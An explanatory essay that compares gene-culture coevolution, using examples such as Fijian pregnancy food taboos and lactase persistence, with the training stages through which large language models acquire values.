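# Gene-culture coevolution as a model of how language models acquire values

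## What is being compared with what?

Gene-culture coevolution, also called dual inheritance theory, is a theory of how human beings came to behave and judge as they do. Biologists and anthropologists developed it in the 1970s and 1980s. According to the theory, people inherit information both through their genes and by learning from one another, and each inheritance changes the conditions under which the other evolves. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also acquire their behaviour in two stages, first through long training on an enormous body of text, then through much shorter training on behaviour that the developer has chosen. Whether models acquire values in anything like the way people do depends on how far this similarity goes.

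### A food taboo in Fiji

On Yasawa Island in Fiji, most pregnant women will not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle. Villagers eat all five at other times, and they prize the eel and the turtle. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, sought to explain these taboos. The animals can carry marine toxins, and the most common, ciguatera, can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk. In a random sample of 60 adults, 58 per cent had suffered fish poisoning at least once. The researchers used 75 women's recollections of 269 pregnancies to calculate that a woman's chance of poisoning was 7 per cent in an ordinary year and 2.7 per cent in a year of breastfeeding. In the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, it was about 30 per cent below the ordinary rate. These figures are consistent with the taboos protecting women but do not prove it, because nearly everyone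 kept the main taboos, so there was no group of rule-breakers to compare with, and pregnant women may be careful in other ways too.

People have to learn that barracuda is forbidden. When the women were asked how they had learned their taboos, most named a mother, grandmother or mother-in-law, and almost a quarter named the *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" whom the village respects for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Fewer than 5 per cent mentioned their own experience.

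Yet the learning seems to depend on untaught dispositions. Henrich and Henrich argue that natural selection has inclined people to learn from those who are older, respected and knowledgeable, and a woman's age and reputation for knowing medicinal plants predicted how many villagers named her as wise. About a fifth of the women also avoided meat from land animals, almost always pork, which poses no such danger from marine toxins. The proposed cause is an evolved readiness to learn to avoid meat, because meat has long carried parasites and germs. The foods that disgusted women in the first trimester were not the taboo foods, so the taboos are not simply the nausea of early pregnancy turned into a rule. All of this evidence comes from interviews, though, and the researchers inferred the inherited disposition from what they observed of the learned rule, without measuring any genes.

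### Genes, culture and inheritance

A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how a body develops and works, and a gene variant is one of its alternative versions. Natural selection happens when carriers of one variant leave more surviving offspring than carriers of another, so that the variant becomes more common over generations without anyone intending it. This requires differences between individuals that are at least partly passed on to the next generation. Children don't inherit a parent's suntan, for example, even if it was useful.

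Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2010), in *Gene–Culture Coevolution in the Age of Genomics*, define culture as the information that individuals acquire from others by social learning, which includes teaching and imitation. The theory is concerned with information that affects behaviour, including values. If a woman gives up barracuda after it makes her ill, and her daughter gives it up because her mother told her to, only the daughter's learning is culture in this sense, because the mother learned from her own experience.

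Calling culture an inheritance is a stronger claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inheritance Systems* (2012) defines an inheritance system as a set of mechanisms that store hereditary information and transmit it between generations, where a "parent" may be anyone from whom the information comes. One system can transmit information by different routes. DNA in the cell nucleus and DNA in the mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing bodies) reach a child differently, but the best-known classification puts both in one genetic system. Some philosophers add a further requirement, either that the mechanism evolved to pass on hereditary information or that it can carry an unlimited range of variants.

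Richerson and colleagues think culture qualifies as an evolving system because people copy one another faithfully enough for traditions to persist while slowly changing. Today's English, for example, descends from Shakespeare's but differs from it. Unlike with genes, learners have some choice about whom and what to copy (the habits behind those choices are called transmission biases), and they learn from friends and strangers as well as parents. Culture can therefore change much faster than genes. When sweet potatoes that tolerate cool weather reached Highland New Guinea a few centuries ago, the population soared and many social and economic innovations followed.

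The Stanford geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published the first mathematical models of cultural transmission in two papers in 1973. Their motive was partly political. The psychologist Arthur Jensen and the physicist William Shockley were arguing that genes explained the gap in IQ scores between Black and white Americans, and *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* (Brinitzer, 2024) recounts how Cavalli-Sforza came to see cultural learning as a way to counter such arguments. *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024) explains that one of the 1973 models followed a trait that children could take from their parents or from other members of the group. The other estimated how much genetic and cultural transmission each add to the resemblance between relatives. In 1981 Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson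 published *Genes, Mind, and Culture*, which gave genes the larger role. They held that genes build biases into what people notice, remember and feel, and that these "epigenetic rules" "influence the way culture is formed" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson instead described culture as a "second system of inheritance", roughly equal to genes, and their *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) became the founding text of dual inheritance theory. Whether genes or culture led remained in dispute. In 2010 Richerson and colleagues favored culture, while conceding that this view "may not always (or ever) be correct".

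### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes the steps developers follow to train one, in order.

Pretraining, which produces a base model, comes first and uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that really followed slightly more probable. Training reduces cross-entropy, the average of −log *p* over all the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. With natural logarithms, −log *p* is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so the loss is larger when the model gave the true token a lower probability.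 Developers choose the text, but the objective includes no judgement of good and bad, so the model is trained to predict insults and kind advice alike.

A base model continues the text it is given, and an answer is only one possible continuation. For example, a pregnant woman might write that her grandmother has forbidden her a certain food, that her doctor says it is safe, and that she has been eating it in secret. She asks whether she should tell her grandmother. The model may answer her, but it may also add another paragraph to her story or produce a page of forum replies, some scolding and some sympathetic. The continuation could express many different attitudes to grandmothers and to lying, each more or less probable depending on the preceding text.

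In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with example answers. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but now on a small, carefully chosen collection. It begins to actually reply to the woman's prompt, as the examples do, addressing her politely and suggesting how to raise the subject.

Preference optimisation works on comparisons. Suppose the model produces two replies, one advising the woman to lie if her grandmother asks, the other saying that she need not bring it up but should not lie about it. A human rater, or another model standing in for one, picks the better. If raters regularly favour the reply that rules out lying, training makes replies of that sort more probable and their rivals less so. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer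 a score. They then adjust the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL term measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Without this penalty, a model can drift into odd text that the reward model scores too highly. Other methods skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of answers.

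Reinforcement learning repeats a cycle of trying, scoring and adjusting, and the score does not have to come from human preferences. It can measure whether a program passes its tests, whether a sum is correct, or how well an answer fits a set of written principles. No test can mark the reply about the grandmother right or wrong, so only a score based on preferences or principles bears directly on it. Training on code or arithmetic may still change the reply indirectly, because every stage alters the same weights. Lin emphasizes this point. Fine-tuning adds new regularities to the weights that hold the model's knowledge and skill, though people often picture it as a removable filter over a neutral core.

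Once training ends, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. Two people who ask the same question may still get different advice, because the company that runs the chatbot usually adds its own instructions to the prompt, and the program picks each token partly at random, according to the model's probabilities.

### Values in people and in models

Human values are the lasting priorities and standards by which people judge actions and outcomes. Protecting one's child and deferring to one's elders are values in this sense, but refusing to eat barracuda is not. Surveys measure values through questions such as how important obedience is in a child, or whether lying can ever be justified. They reach many people cheaply and record what people say about themselves. Behavioural games record what people will give up. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and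 colleagues, 2013) describes sharing experiments in which children give up their own rewards to avoid an unequal division. They do so from about the age of four when they would get less than another child, but only from about eight when they would get more.

Adults show the same asymmetry. *Reward type influences adults’ rejections of inequality* adds that cultures differ in when a sense of fairness appears and in whether merit or equality prevails. As with the taboos, the common pattern may reflect an inherited disposition and the variation learned rules. But the common pattern could also be partly learned, since even a four-year-old has spent four years around other people.

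Model values are the normative considerations that regularly influence a model's answers and actions. The term does not imply that a model has experiences, and Lin warns against taking a fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. To measure these values, researchers can give a model cases where considerations compete, such as honesty and sparing someone's feelings, and record which one it favors. A single answer is weak evidence because the model might answer differently if asked again. Honesty is one of the model's values if it consistently advises against lying to a grandmother, an employer and a customer, but not if that advice changes when the question is reworded. Researchers can also give a model the questionnaires they give people, but its description of itself is also generated text and may not match what it does when considerations compete.

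### Stages, systems and coevolution

Genes and culture are two inheritance systems, and an inheritance system needs generations and some means of storing variants and passing them on. Pretraining and fine-tuning are two stages, but two stages don't make two inheritance systems. A child learns manners at home and then at school, and both stages are social learning. Within a single training run, the base model and the finished chatbot are more like one individual at two ages than like parent and child. Finding two inheritance systems here would require looking across successive models and showing that two bodies of information pass from one model to the next by different mechanisms.

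Even that would fall short of coevolution. Biologists mostly use Daniel Janzen's strict 1980 definition, quoted in The Molecular Ecologist's *Don’t ask “When is it coevolution?” — ask “How is it coevolution?”* (2023), in which a trait in one population evolves in response to a trait in another, and the other population then evolves in response to that change. Janzen was writing about pairs of populations, and mainly wanted to stop people from calling any two well-matched species coevolved. The article considers his definition too narrow, because species also shape one another in looser ways. Still, the requirement that each side respond to the other also applies to genes and culture, which Richerson and colleagues compare to two partners in a symbiosis living in one body. *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity* treats causation in both directions as arguably the theory's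 most important hallmark.

The Fijian taboos do not meet this standard. Inherited dispositions may influence which taboos spread, but Henrich and Henrich offer no evidence that the taboos have made any gene variant more or less common. Farming comes closer, because diets rich in starch appear to have favoured people with extra copies of the gene for amylase, an enzyme that digests starch. That is an influence of culture on genes, but strictly the loop is complete only if the change in digestion then changed what people grew or cooked.

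For language models, then, the question is whether two kinds of heritable information pass by different means from one generation of models to the next, and whether a change in either kind affects which variants of the other survive. A single training run cannot meet the second condition, because pretraining ends before fine-tuning begins. Fine-tuning can influence pretraining only through a later model, either because that model is pretrained on text written by earlier chatbots or because developers make changes after seeing how the previous model behaved.

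## How do genes and culture change each other?

Genes and culture both change as their variants become more or less common. A gene variant that is rare in one millennium may be common a few millennia later, and a taboo that a few families keep may spread across a whole island. The theory uses one formula for the spread of gene variants and others for cultural variants. A genetic change can alter the numbers that go into the cultural formulas, and a cultural change can alter those that go into the genetic one.

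### How a gene variant spreads

Let *p* be a variant's share of all the copies of a gene in a population. Suppose it leaves 1 + *s* copies in the next generation for every copy that its rival leaves, where *s* is the selection coefficient, its proportional reproductive advantage. Its share in the next generation is its own copies divided by all copies:

p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + sp)

The odds, p/(1 − p), are easier to follow, because they are multiplied by 1 + *s* each generation. A variant at 1 per cent has odds of 1 to 99, and at 50 per cent the odds are even, so its odds must grow 99-fold to rise from 1 to 50 per cent. If *s* is 0.86 per cent, that takes ln 99 / ln 1.0086, or about 537 generations, which is about 15,000 years at 28 years a generation.

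The figure of 0.86 per cent comes from *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026). It is the median estimate for variants with strong evidence of selection, excluding the HLA region, a dense cluster of immune genes. The paper's statistical model uses time steps of two 29-year generations, so the odds grow only about half as fast as in the formula above. The same rise would therefore take about 1,070 generations, or 31,000 years. In 10,000 years, roughly the age of farming, such a variant would go from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent.

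The formula also holds *s* constant, although a variant that helps in one century can do harm in another. One variant that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis rose from almost nothing to about 9 per cent of gene copies in West Eurasia between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell back to about 3 per cent. The formula leaves out chance, which matters most in small populations, and migrants, who bring their own variants. Both matter a great deal, since Akbari and colleagues attribute only about 2 per cent of the change in variant frequencies to selection in a consistent direction.

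### How a cultural variant spreads

Boyd and Richerson built their models of culture from what a single learner does. Suppose a share *q* of the households in a herding village turn their milk into yoghurt and the rest drink it fresh. A newcomer watches two households. If both do the same thing, she does it too. If they differ, she chooses yoghurt with probability (1 + B)/2, so that B = 0 is a coin toss and B = 1 is a certainty. Perhaps she likes the taste, or has noticed that it gives her fewer cramps. Since the two households differ with probability 2q(1 − q), the share making yoghurt changes by

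Δq = Bq(1 − q)

This is content bias, a preference for a variant because of what it is. Yoghurt spreads slowly when it is rare, because few newcomers see any, and slowly again when nearly everyone makes it. If B is 0.05 a year, the odds that a household makes yoghurt grow by about 5 per cent a year, and the share of households making it rises from 1 to 50 per cent in about 92 years (ln 99 / 0.05, treating the change as continuous).

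That is over 160 times faster than the gene variant, though the comparison depends on the numbers chosen. A cultural variant with a B of only 0.0086 would still take only about 530 years, because people can change their habits every year, while a generation takes 28 years. If children learned only from their parents and never changed their minds, even a B of 0.05 would take 92 generations, or about 2,600 years. Most of culture's speed therefore comes from how often people learn and from whom.

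Content bias produces an S-shaped adoption curve over time, similar to the curves for many real innovations. Joseph Henrich argued in 2001 that such curves are a sign of social learning, since his model of people learning from their own surroundings did not produce them. In *Cultural evolution*, Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues (2024) report the philosopher Tim Lewens's objection that Henrich defined learning from one's surroundings so broadly that it includes learning from other people. That kind of learning could therefore also produce an S-shaped curve, so the curve alone is weak evidence of copying.

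Conformist bias depends on how common a variant is. Someone who copies one person at random already follows the majority more often than not, and this leaves *q* unchanged on average. A conformist follows the majority more often than its size warrants. If each learner watches three people and gives the majority among them extra weight D, between 0 and 1, the change is

Δq = Dq(1 − q)(2q − 1)

The last factor is negative below 50 per cent and positive above it, so conformity makes rare variants rarer and common ones more common. It can therefore prevent a good idea from spreading. If both biases act and their effects add, yoghurt-making with B = 0.05 will die out in a village with D = 0.1 unless at least a quarter of households already do it. Conformity also helps explain how neighbouring groups can keep different customs while people move between them.

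Prestige bias depends on who holds the variant, as when women on Yasawa learned taboos from the respected "wise women". Richerson and colleagues note that learners also favour people who are successful or of their own sex and ethnic group. If people copy those who hold a variant 1 + *a* times as often as they copy others, the variant spreads by the gene formula with *a* in place of *s*. A variant can spread this way even if it isn't useful. A village might copy both a respected healer's remedies and the way she ties her hair, though only the remedies earned her respect.

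Cultural variants pass from parents to children, from other elders to the young, and between people of the same age. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, use a formula from animal breeding to compare these routes with genetic inheritance:

ΔZ = h²S / G

Here ΔZ is the change in a trait per unit of time, S is how far the chosen "parents" differ from the average, h² is the share of variation that learners or offspring inherit, and G is the time between receiving something and passing it on. G is decades for genes but can be seconds for gossip. Learners can also raise S by choosing only the best people to copy, and teachers can raise h² by correcting mistakes. But having many cultural parents tends to lower S, and h² may vary widely between kinds of knowledge, so the formula doesn't give a single figure for how much faster culture changes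 than genes.

### Selection in ancient DNA

If culture alters selection on genes, selection should have changed when people's ways of life did. Akbari and colleagues looked for selection in the DNA of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East, spanning 18,000 years, and 6,438 modern people. For each of 9.7 million variants, they tested whether the date a person lived helped predict the variant's frequency, after accounting for how people in the sample were related. They found 479 separate places in the genome, or loci, with a more than 99 per cent probability of directional selection, 410 of them outside the HLA region. A 2024 scan had found 21 loci.

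The selected variants accounted for 5.7 times as much of the inherited variation in immune, blood and inflammatory traits as their number would predict. Selection on these traits was also stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming, possibly because new diets, denser settlement and living beside animals exposed people to new diseases. The timing fits gene-culture coevolution, although DNA alone is not enough to identify the cause.

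For behavioural traits the corresponding figure was 1.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.46, and for mental and psychiatric traits it was 0.99. Neither differs detectably from 1, the value expected by chance. But when the researchers added up the tiny effects of many variants, they found that the combinations associated today with higher intelligence-test scores and more schooling had become more common over 10,000 years, by 0.74 and 0.63 standard deviations. The combination associated with schizophrenia had declined by 0.74. Their explanation is that selection on brain traits is spread across so many variants that hardly any single one passes the test. The schizophrenia signal disappeared only after they removed 825 loci.

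It is hard to say what selection acted on in these cases. For most of the period nobody went to school, and many of the variants linked to schooling also lower the risk of traits related to diabetes. The schooling result held when the researchers used effects measured in East Asians, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of European migrations. But years of schooling are not a value, and a trend in the variants that predict them is poor evidence of a trend in what people cared about.

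### Milk and the feedback loop

Lactase persistence is the standard example of coevolution. Infants digest lactose, the sugar in milk, with an enzyme called lactase, and most people make much less of it as they grow up. Some people carry a variant near the lactase gene that keeps the gene active in adulthood, and one copy of the variant is enough.

In *Not by selection alone*, Kasser, Lala and colleagues describe how genes and culture could change each other in a loop. People learn from one another to keep and milk animals, which puts milk into the adult diet. Adults who can digest it then leave more children, and the genetic variant that lets them do so spreads. As more people digest milk, dairying becomes more rewarding, so more people take it up or depend on it more heavily.

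*Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021) describes a broad consensus that dairying came before lactase persistence became common, rather than catching on only where people could already digest milk. Different variants cause persistence in different parts of the world, and it would be a strange coincidence if each had become common before the local herders started milking. In *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe*, Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) add that persistence is unlikely to have been much use without fresh milk.

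Archaeological evidence supports the view that dairying came before lactase persistence became common, but it does not show that milk use drove the variant's spread. In *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, Evershed and colleagues (2022) assembled 6,899 animal-fat residues from pottery at 554 sites. Milk use was widespread from the start of farming in Europe, but the main European variant for lactase persistence became reasonably common only around 2000 BC, thousands of years later. If milk use had driven selection, the variant should have spread fastest where people used the most milk. A model built on that assumption fitted the ancient DNA no better than one with constant selection everywhere.

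Milk also seems to do little harm to healthy adults without the variant. Among British volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study, about 92 per cent of those without it mainly used fresh cow's milk, and the variant had no meaningful association with mortality or number of children. Evershed and colleagues therefore suggest that selection acted mostly when people were starving or ill. Diarrhoea is unpleasant for a well-fed adult but can kill someone in either condition. They used swings in population as a proxy for famine and settlement density as a proxy for disease. The ancient DNA was 689 times more probable under a model in which selection followed population swings than under constant selection, and 284 times more probable under one in which it followed settlement density. Both proxies are indirect, and other things may have varied along with them.

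A shortage of sunlight may also have favoured the persistence variant. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* (Le and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of selection on genes related to vitamin D in the same period, and suggests that milk helped people short of sunlight get enough calcium. Evershed and colleagues found that sunlight explained the data better than constant selection did, but they found almost no link between the variant and vitamin D levels or bone density in living people. Selection may even have acted on this part of the genome for some other reason. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (Irving-Pease and colleagues, 2024) estimates *s* at 1.94 per cent for the persistence variant, but reports that most of the other selected variants around it began to spread earlier.

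In much of South Asia, migration explains the variant's spread better than selection does. Kerdoncuff, Marohn and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, examined about 8,000 genomes and found that the variant's frequency closely followed the share of ancestry from herders of the Eurasian steppe. The exceptions were two herding peoples, the Toda of South India and the Gujjar of Pakistan. About 90 per cent of each can digest milk as adults, far more than their ancestry predicts, and their DNA shows signs of strong selection. Culture may also help spread genes without selection. Kasser and colleagues point out that wagons and horse riding may have enabled steppe herders to spread across Europe, taking their genes with them.

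Dairying can also go on for thousands of years without the variant becoming common. Antonosyan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2026), in *Palaeoproteomic and genetic insights into millennial-scale dairy consumption in Armenia*, found milk proteins in the hardened dental plaque of people who lived in Armenia as early as the second millennium BC. Yet the European variant makes up only 6 to 8 per cent of gene copies among Armenians today. The researchers suggest that fermentation explains this, since turning milk into yoghurt or cheese removes much of the lactose. If so, fermentation reduced the selection pressure that dairying had created.

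Richerson and colleagues connect such cases with the Baldwin effect, in which learning within a lifetime changes which inherited dispositions selection favours, without encoding what people learned in their genes. Flexible behaviour can protect people from selection, as eating yoghurt may have done in Armenia, but it can also expose them to new selection pressures. Clothing, shelter and fire allowed people from tropical Africa to survive in cold places with little sunlight, where selection then favoured stockier bodies and lighter skin.

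There is much less evidence that lactase persistence changed herding and milk drinking in turn. Persistence may have made herding more rewarding, as Kasser and colleagues suggest, but in the UK Biobank the variant was only weakly associated with how much milk people drank. Milk consumption in China has risen more than 25-fold in five decades although very few people there carry a persistence variant. Janzen's strict definition of coevolution requires change in both directions, and in this textbook case culture's effect on genes is well supported while the reverse effect is mostly just plausible.

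### Rogers's paradox

The loop also depends on people having evolved the capacity to learn from others. Copying saves the effort of working things out, but the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that this doesn't fully explain why the capacity evolved.

In a simple example, the right behaviour adds 10 units of reproductive success and working it out for oneself takes away 3, so an individual learner always ends up with 7. A copier loses nothing, but gains the 10 only if the person copied was right and the world has not changed since. The world changes in one generation out of ten. When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy has worked out the answer, so they are right 90 per cent of the time and average 9. Copying therefore spreads, and copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be generations out of date. Once about 74 per cent of the population are copiers,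 they are right only 70 per cent of the time and average 7, the same as individual learners.

At that point neither type has an advantage, and average fitness is the same as it was before anyone copied. Natural selection has favoured copying without making the population better adapted. This is awkward for the theory, because humans have spread over most of the planet partly by learning from one another.

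The main resolution, which Boyd and Richerson developed in 1995, is that real people can do both, copying when it works and finding out for themselves when it does not. Suppose everyone copies first, can tell without losing any units whether the result is good, and loses 3 units working out the answer only if it is bad. Everyone then ends up with the right behaviour and loses units only when the world has changed, so the average is 9.7. Even if checking used up units too, people would still do better than 7 as long as it used fewer than 2.7. Copying can also help if each generation improves on what it receives, so that learners acquire things that none of them could have invented alone.

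Models that Richerson and colleagues cite suggest that a resource-intensive capacity for culture is most advantageous when conditions change over one to a few tens of generations. If conditions change more slowly, genes can adapt using fewer resources, and if they change faster, what the previous generation knew is of little use.

### Which system leads?

Edward O. Wilson wrote in *On Human Nature* (1978) that genes hold culture on a leash. He thought the leash was very long, but expected it to constrain values according to their effects on the human gene pool. On this view, a society can hold a value that reduces its members' reproduction, but not indefinitely.

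The gene formula gives some idea of how long Wilson's leash might be. Suppose a universal custom reduces people's offspring by 1 per cent (falling birth rates are the usual modern example of culture working against reproduction). A gene variant that made its carriers ignore the custom would have an advantage of at most about 1 per cent. It would take roughly 460 generations, or 13,000 years, to rise from a frequency of 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and by then the custom would probably have changed many times. Selection this slow therefore only weakly constrains particular customs. Wilson's case is stronger if genes act earlier, through the epigenetic rules that he and Lumsden proposed, because these could make some customs hard to learn or unattractive from the start.

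Boyd and Richerson treat culture as more independent of genes, because conformity and prestige can spread a variant regardless of its effect on reproduction, and a custom that lasts long enough can change which genes selection favours. They think this may be how people evolved their unusual willingness to cooperate with distant relatives. In their account, groups with more cooperative customs outcompeted others, and within those groups selection favoured people who learned and followed the rules (a disposition known as norm psychology). Richerson and colleagues also report evidence against their own view. The large modern human brain appeared perhaps 150,000 years before the elaborate tools and art of the Upper Palaeolithic, but if culture drove genetic change, complex culture would be expected to come first. They suggest that populations may have been too small until then to build up complex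 culture.

Waring and Wood argue that culture is taking over from genes as the main way humans adapt. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Wood says that "cultural evolution eats genetic evolution for breakfast". Their examples include glasses, which correct poor eyesight before selection can act on it, and caesarean sections, which save mothers and babies who would once have died. Waring and Wood also expect people's survival to depend increasingly on their group and less on their own genes, because hospitals and schools belong to groups.

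They propose to measure the shift by culture's share of the variation in people's traits that culture and genes together explain. They do not yet have a long record of that share, so they cannot yet show whether it is rising. The ancient DNA is a reason for caution, because if farming and towns strengthened selection on immune genes, as the Bronze Age results suggest, then faster cultural change has sometimes meant more genetic adaptation. Caesarean sections also change genetic evolution by allowing variants to persist that selection would once have removed. Genes may therefore keep changing quickly even if culture solves most new problems first.

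### Do people copy ideas at all?

All the cultural formulas above assume that learners adopt one of the variants they observe. Dan Sperber and other cultural attraction theorists object that people cannot copy an idea directly. A girl in Yasawa hears what her grandmother says about fish, sees what her grandmother leaves on her plate, and works out a rule using what she already knows and finds plausible. Waring and Wood agree that learners reconstruct what they learn. Attraction theorists think this reconstruction matters more than whom people choose to copy, because many learners may change an idea in the same direction.

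Suppose 10 per cent of girls who hear a list of five forbidden animals conclude that all large fish are forbidden, while 2 per cent of those who hear the broader rule conclude that only the five animals are. The broader rule will settle at five-sixths of the population, where the two kinds of mistake balance, even if nobody held it at first and nobody prefers to copy those who do. Content bias, by contrast, cannot spread a variant that nobody holds. A tradition may therefore look stable because people keep arriving at the same idea, even though each act of transmission is unreliable.

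Henrich and Boyd replied in 2002 that reconstruction and selection are compatible. If learners drift towards several ideas and seldom cross from one to another, each idea behaves much like a variant in the formulas, and even weak biases can decide which becomes common. The disagreement is then partly about how common mistakes are and how strong the biases are. In the taboo example, mistakes change the population by up to 10 per cent at each step, and a content bias of 0.05 would do little to stop them. If only one girl in a thousand misheard the rule, the bias would matter far more. Such cases are hard to settle because, as Nichols and colleagues complain, researchers use "copying", "imitation" and "social learning" inconsistently, so two experiments on copying may measure different things.

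Attraction may be one way that genes hold culture on Wilson's leash. If learners everywhere drift towards the same rules because of an inherited psychology, genes influence culture each time someone learns a rule, even without selection. But learners may also drift because of other things their society taught them. A girl who already believes that large fish are dangerous will easily accept a ban on them, and watching one village pass on its taboos would not show whether she inherited that readiness or learned it.

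## How much do genes and culture each contribute to human values?

Dual inheritance theorists mostly hold that genes supply social emotions and a capacity to absorb a group's rules, while culture supplies much of what the rules require. A girl on Yasawa would inherit a readiness to feel ashamed of breaking a taboo, and would learn from her grandmother that the taboo covers barracuda. In 2006 the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich described the inherited part as two mechanisms. One automatically picks up the surrounding community's rules from early childhood. The other stores those rules and makes people want to follow them and angry with anyone who doesn't. Sripada and Stich left open whether any of the rules themselves are inborn. In *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, Chudek and Henrich explain how evolution could have produced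 such a psychology for norms, by which they mean standards of behaviour that people learn from their community and enforce on one another.

### How enforcement could select for quick learners

In Chudek and Henrich's account, once people depended on techniques that nobody could invent alone, those who learned well from others left more children. Learners favoured prestigious people and majorities, so members of a group came to resemble one another, and being different became a disadvantage. For example, a man who used his own signal for a snake could not warn his neighbours or understand their warnings. This first pressure had little to do with morality. More pressure came when people began to punish rule-breakers, or simply stopped helping them.

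An invented example illustrates how strong that later pressure could be. Suppose keeping a rule reduces people's expected number of surviving children by 1 per cent, and breaking it reduces that number by 10 per cent because neighbours then refuse to help. If one in ten quick learners and three in ten slow learners break the rule, quick learners lose 1.9 per cent on average and slow learners 3.7 per cent. A gene variant for quick learning would then have a selection coefficient of about 1.9 per cent, and its frequency would rise from 1 to 50 per cent in about 250 generations, or 7,000 years.

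This calculation doesn't depend on whether the rule is beneficial, so enforcement can keep a useless or harmful custom going. Chudek and Henrich's examples include female infibulation and a form of cannibalism that spreads disease. The calculation doesn't depend on the rule's content either. Customs tend to change long before selection can spread a gene variant for liking one of them, but a variant that helps people learn whatever rule is in force keeps its advantage as customs change. This is a good theoretical reason to expect genes to supply the capacity to learn rules and culture to supply their content. It is a weaker reason for rules that most societies share, such as those against killing, because selection would have had time to act on those directly.

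The example also takes punishment for granted, although punishing people takes effort and may provoke revenge. Chudek and Henrich review several models of how punishment could persist. People may lose nothing by refusing to help someone with a bad reputation, communities can punish those who fail to punish, and they can pool resources for something like a police force. All of these are stable once they are common but cannot spread when rare. A norm that requires sacrifice therefore needs some luck, or an influential leader in a small group, to get started.

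People who have internalised a norm keep it for its own sake, even when nobody is watching. It isn't obvious why selection would favour this over keeping norms only when doing so benefits the person. In the example above, someone gains by breaking the rule in secret if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. But someone who often misjudges that chance, or finds an immediate gain hard to resist, may do better never to consider breaking the rule. Chudek and Henrich suggest both reasons, and treat shame, guilt and pride as emotions that serve the same purpose.

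The economist Herbert Gintis modelled internalisation mathematically. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* places his work among the "norm-utility" models, in which people value keeping a norm as well as what they gain materially. In simplified form, a person chooses the action with the highest value of

material gain + w × satisfaction from keeping the norm

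where *w* measures how strongly that person has internalised norms, and can itself evolve. Gintis argued that a high *w* could spread because many norms, such as storing food for the winter, benefit whoever keeps them. Norms of self-sacrifice could then spread by the same route, as long as they cost people less than the useful norms bring in. On this argument, altruism is a side effect of a capacity that usually pays.

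### Tribal social instincts

Gintis's argument explains how people could come to hold self-sacrificing norms, but not why so many norms favour cooperation, since enforcement can sustain almost any norm. Richerson and Boyd explain this by competition between groups, which they combined with genetic change in their "tribal social instincts" hypothesis of 1998. Cooperative groups may conquer or outgrow their rivals, neighbours may imitate them, and migrants may prefer to join them. Inside such groups, people who couldn't live by the rules would have been punished more and found it harder to marry. Over many generations, selection would then have favoured sympathy, loyalty to the group and attention to signs of membership such as dialect. These dispositions would add to older ones towards relatives and trusted partners, which people share with other primates.

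The genetic half of the hypothesis has little direct support. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues concede in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* that the established cases of culture driving genetic change involve traits such as milk digestion and malaria resistance, and that none involves a gene for behaviour. The ancient DNA that Akbari and colleagues analysed does not settle the question, because variants linked to behavioural traits showed no clear excess of selection.

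The cultural half is easier to test, because competition can spread a costly custom only if groups differ enough. Researchers measure the difference with F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of all variation in a trait that lies between groups. If 70 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of an equally large one approve of cattle raiding, F<sub>ST</sub> is 0.16, and the other 84 per cent of the variation is between members of the same group. A cooperative custom spreads if

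F<sub>ST</sub> × B > (1 − F<sub>ST</sub>) × C

where B is how much better a group does if everyone cooperates than if nobody does, and C is how far cooperators fall behind the other members of their own group. When F<sub>ST</sub> is 0.1, B must be more than nine times C.

In 2009, Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring countries. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs, and published genetic figures. F<sub>ST</sub>, the share of variation that lies between groups rather than within them, was roughly ten times as high for culture as for genes. Competition between groups therefore has much more cultural than genetic variation to act on, although Bell and his colleagues did not test whether such competition had occurred.

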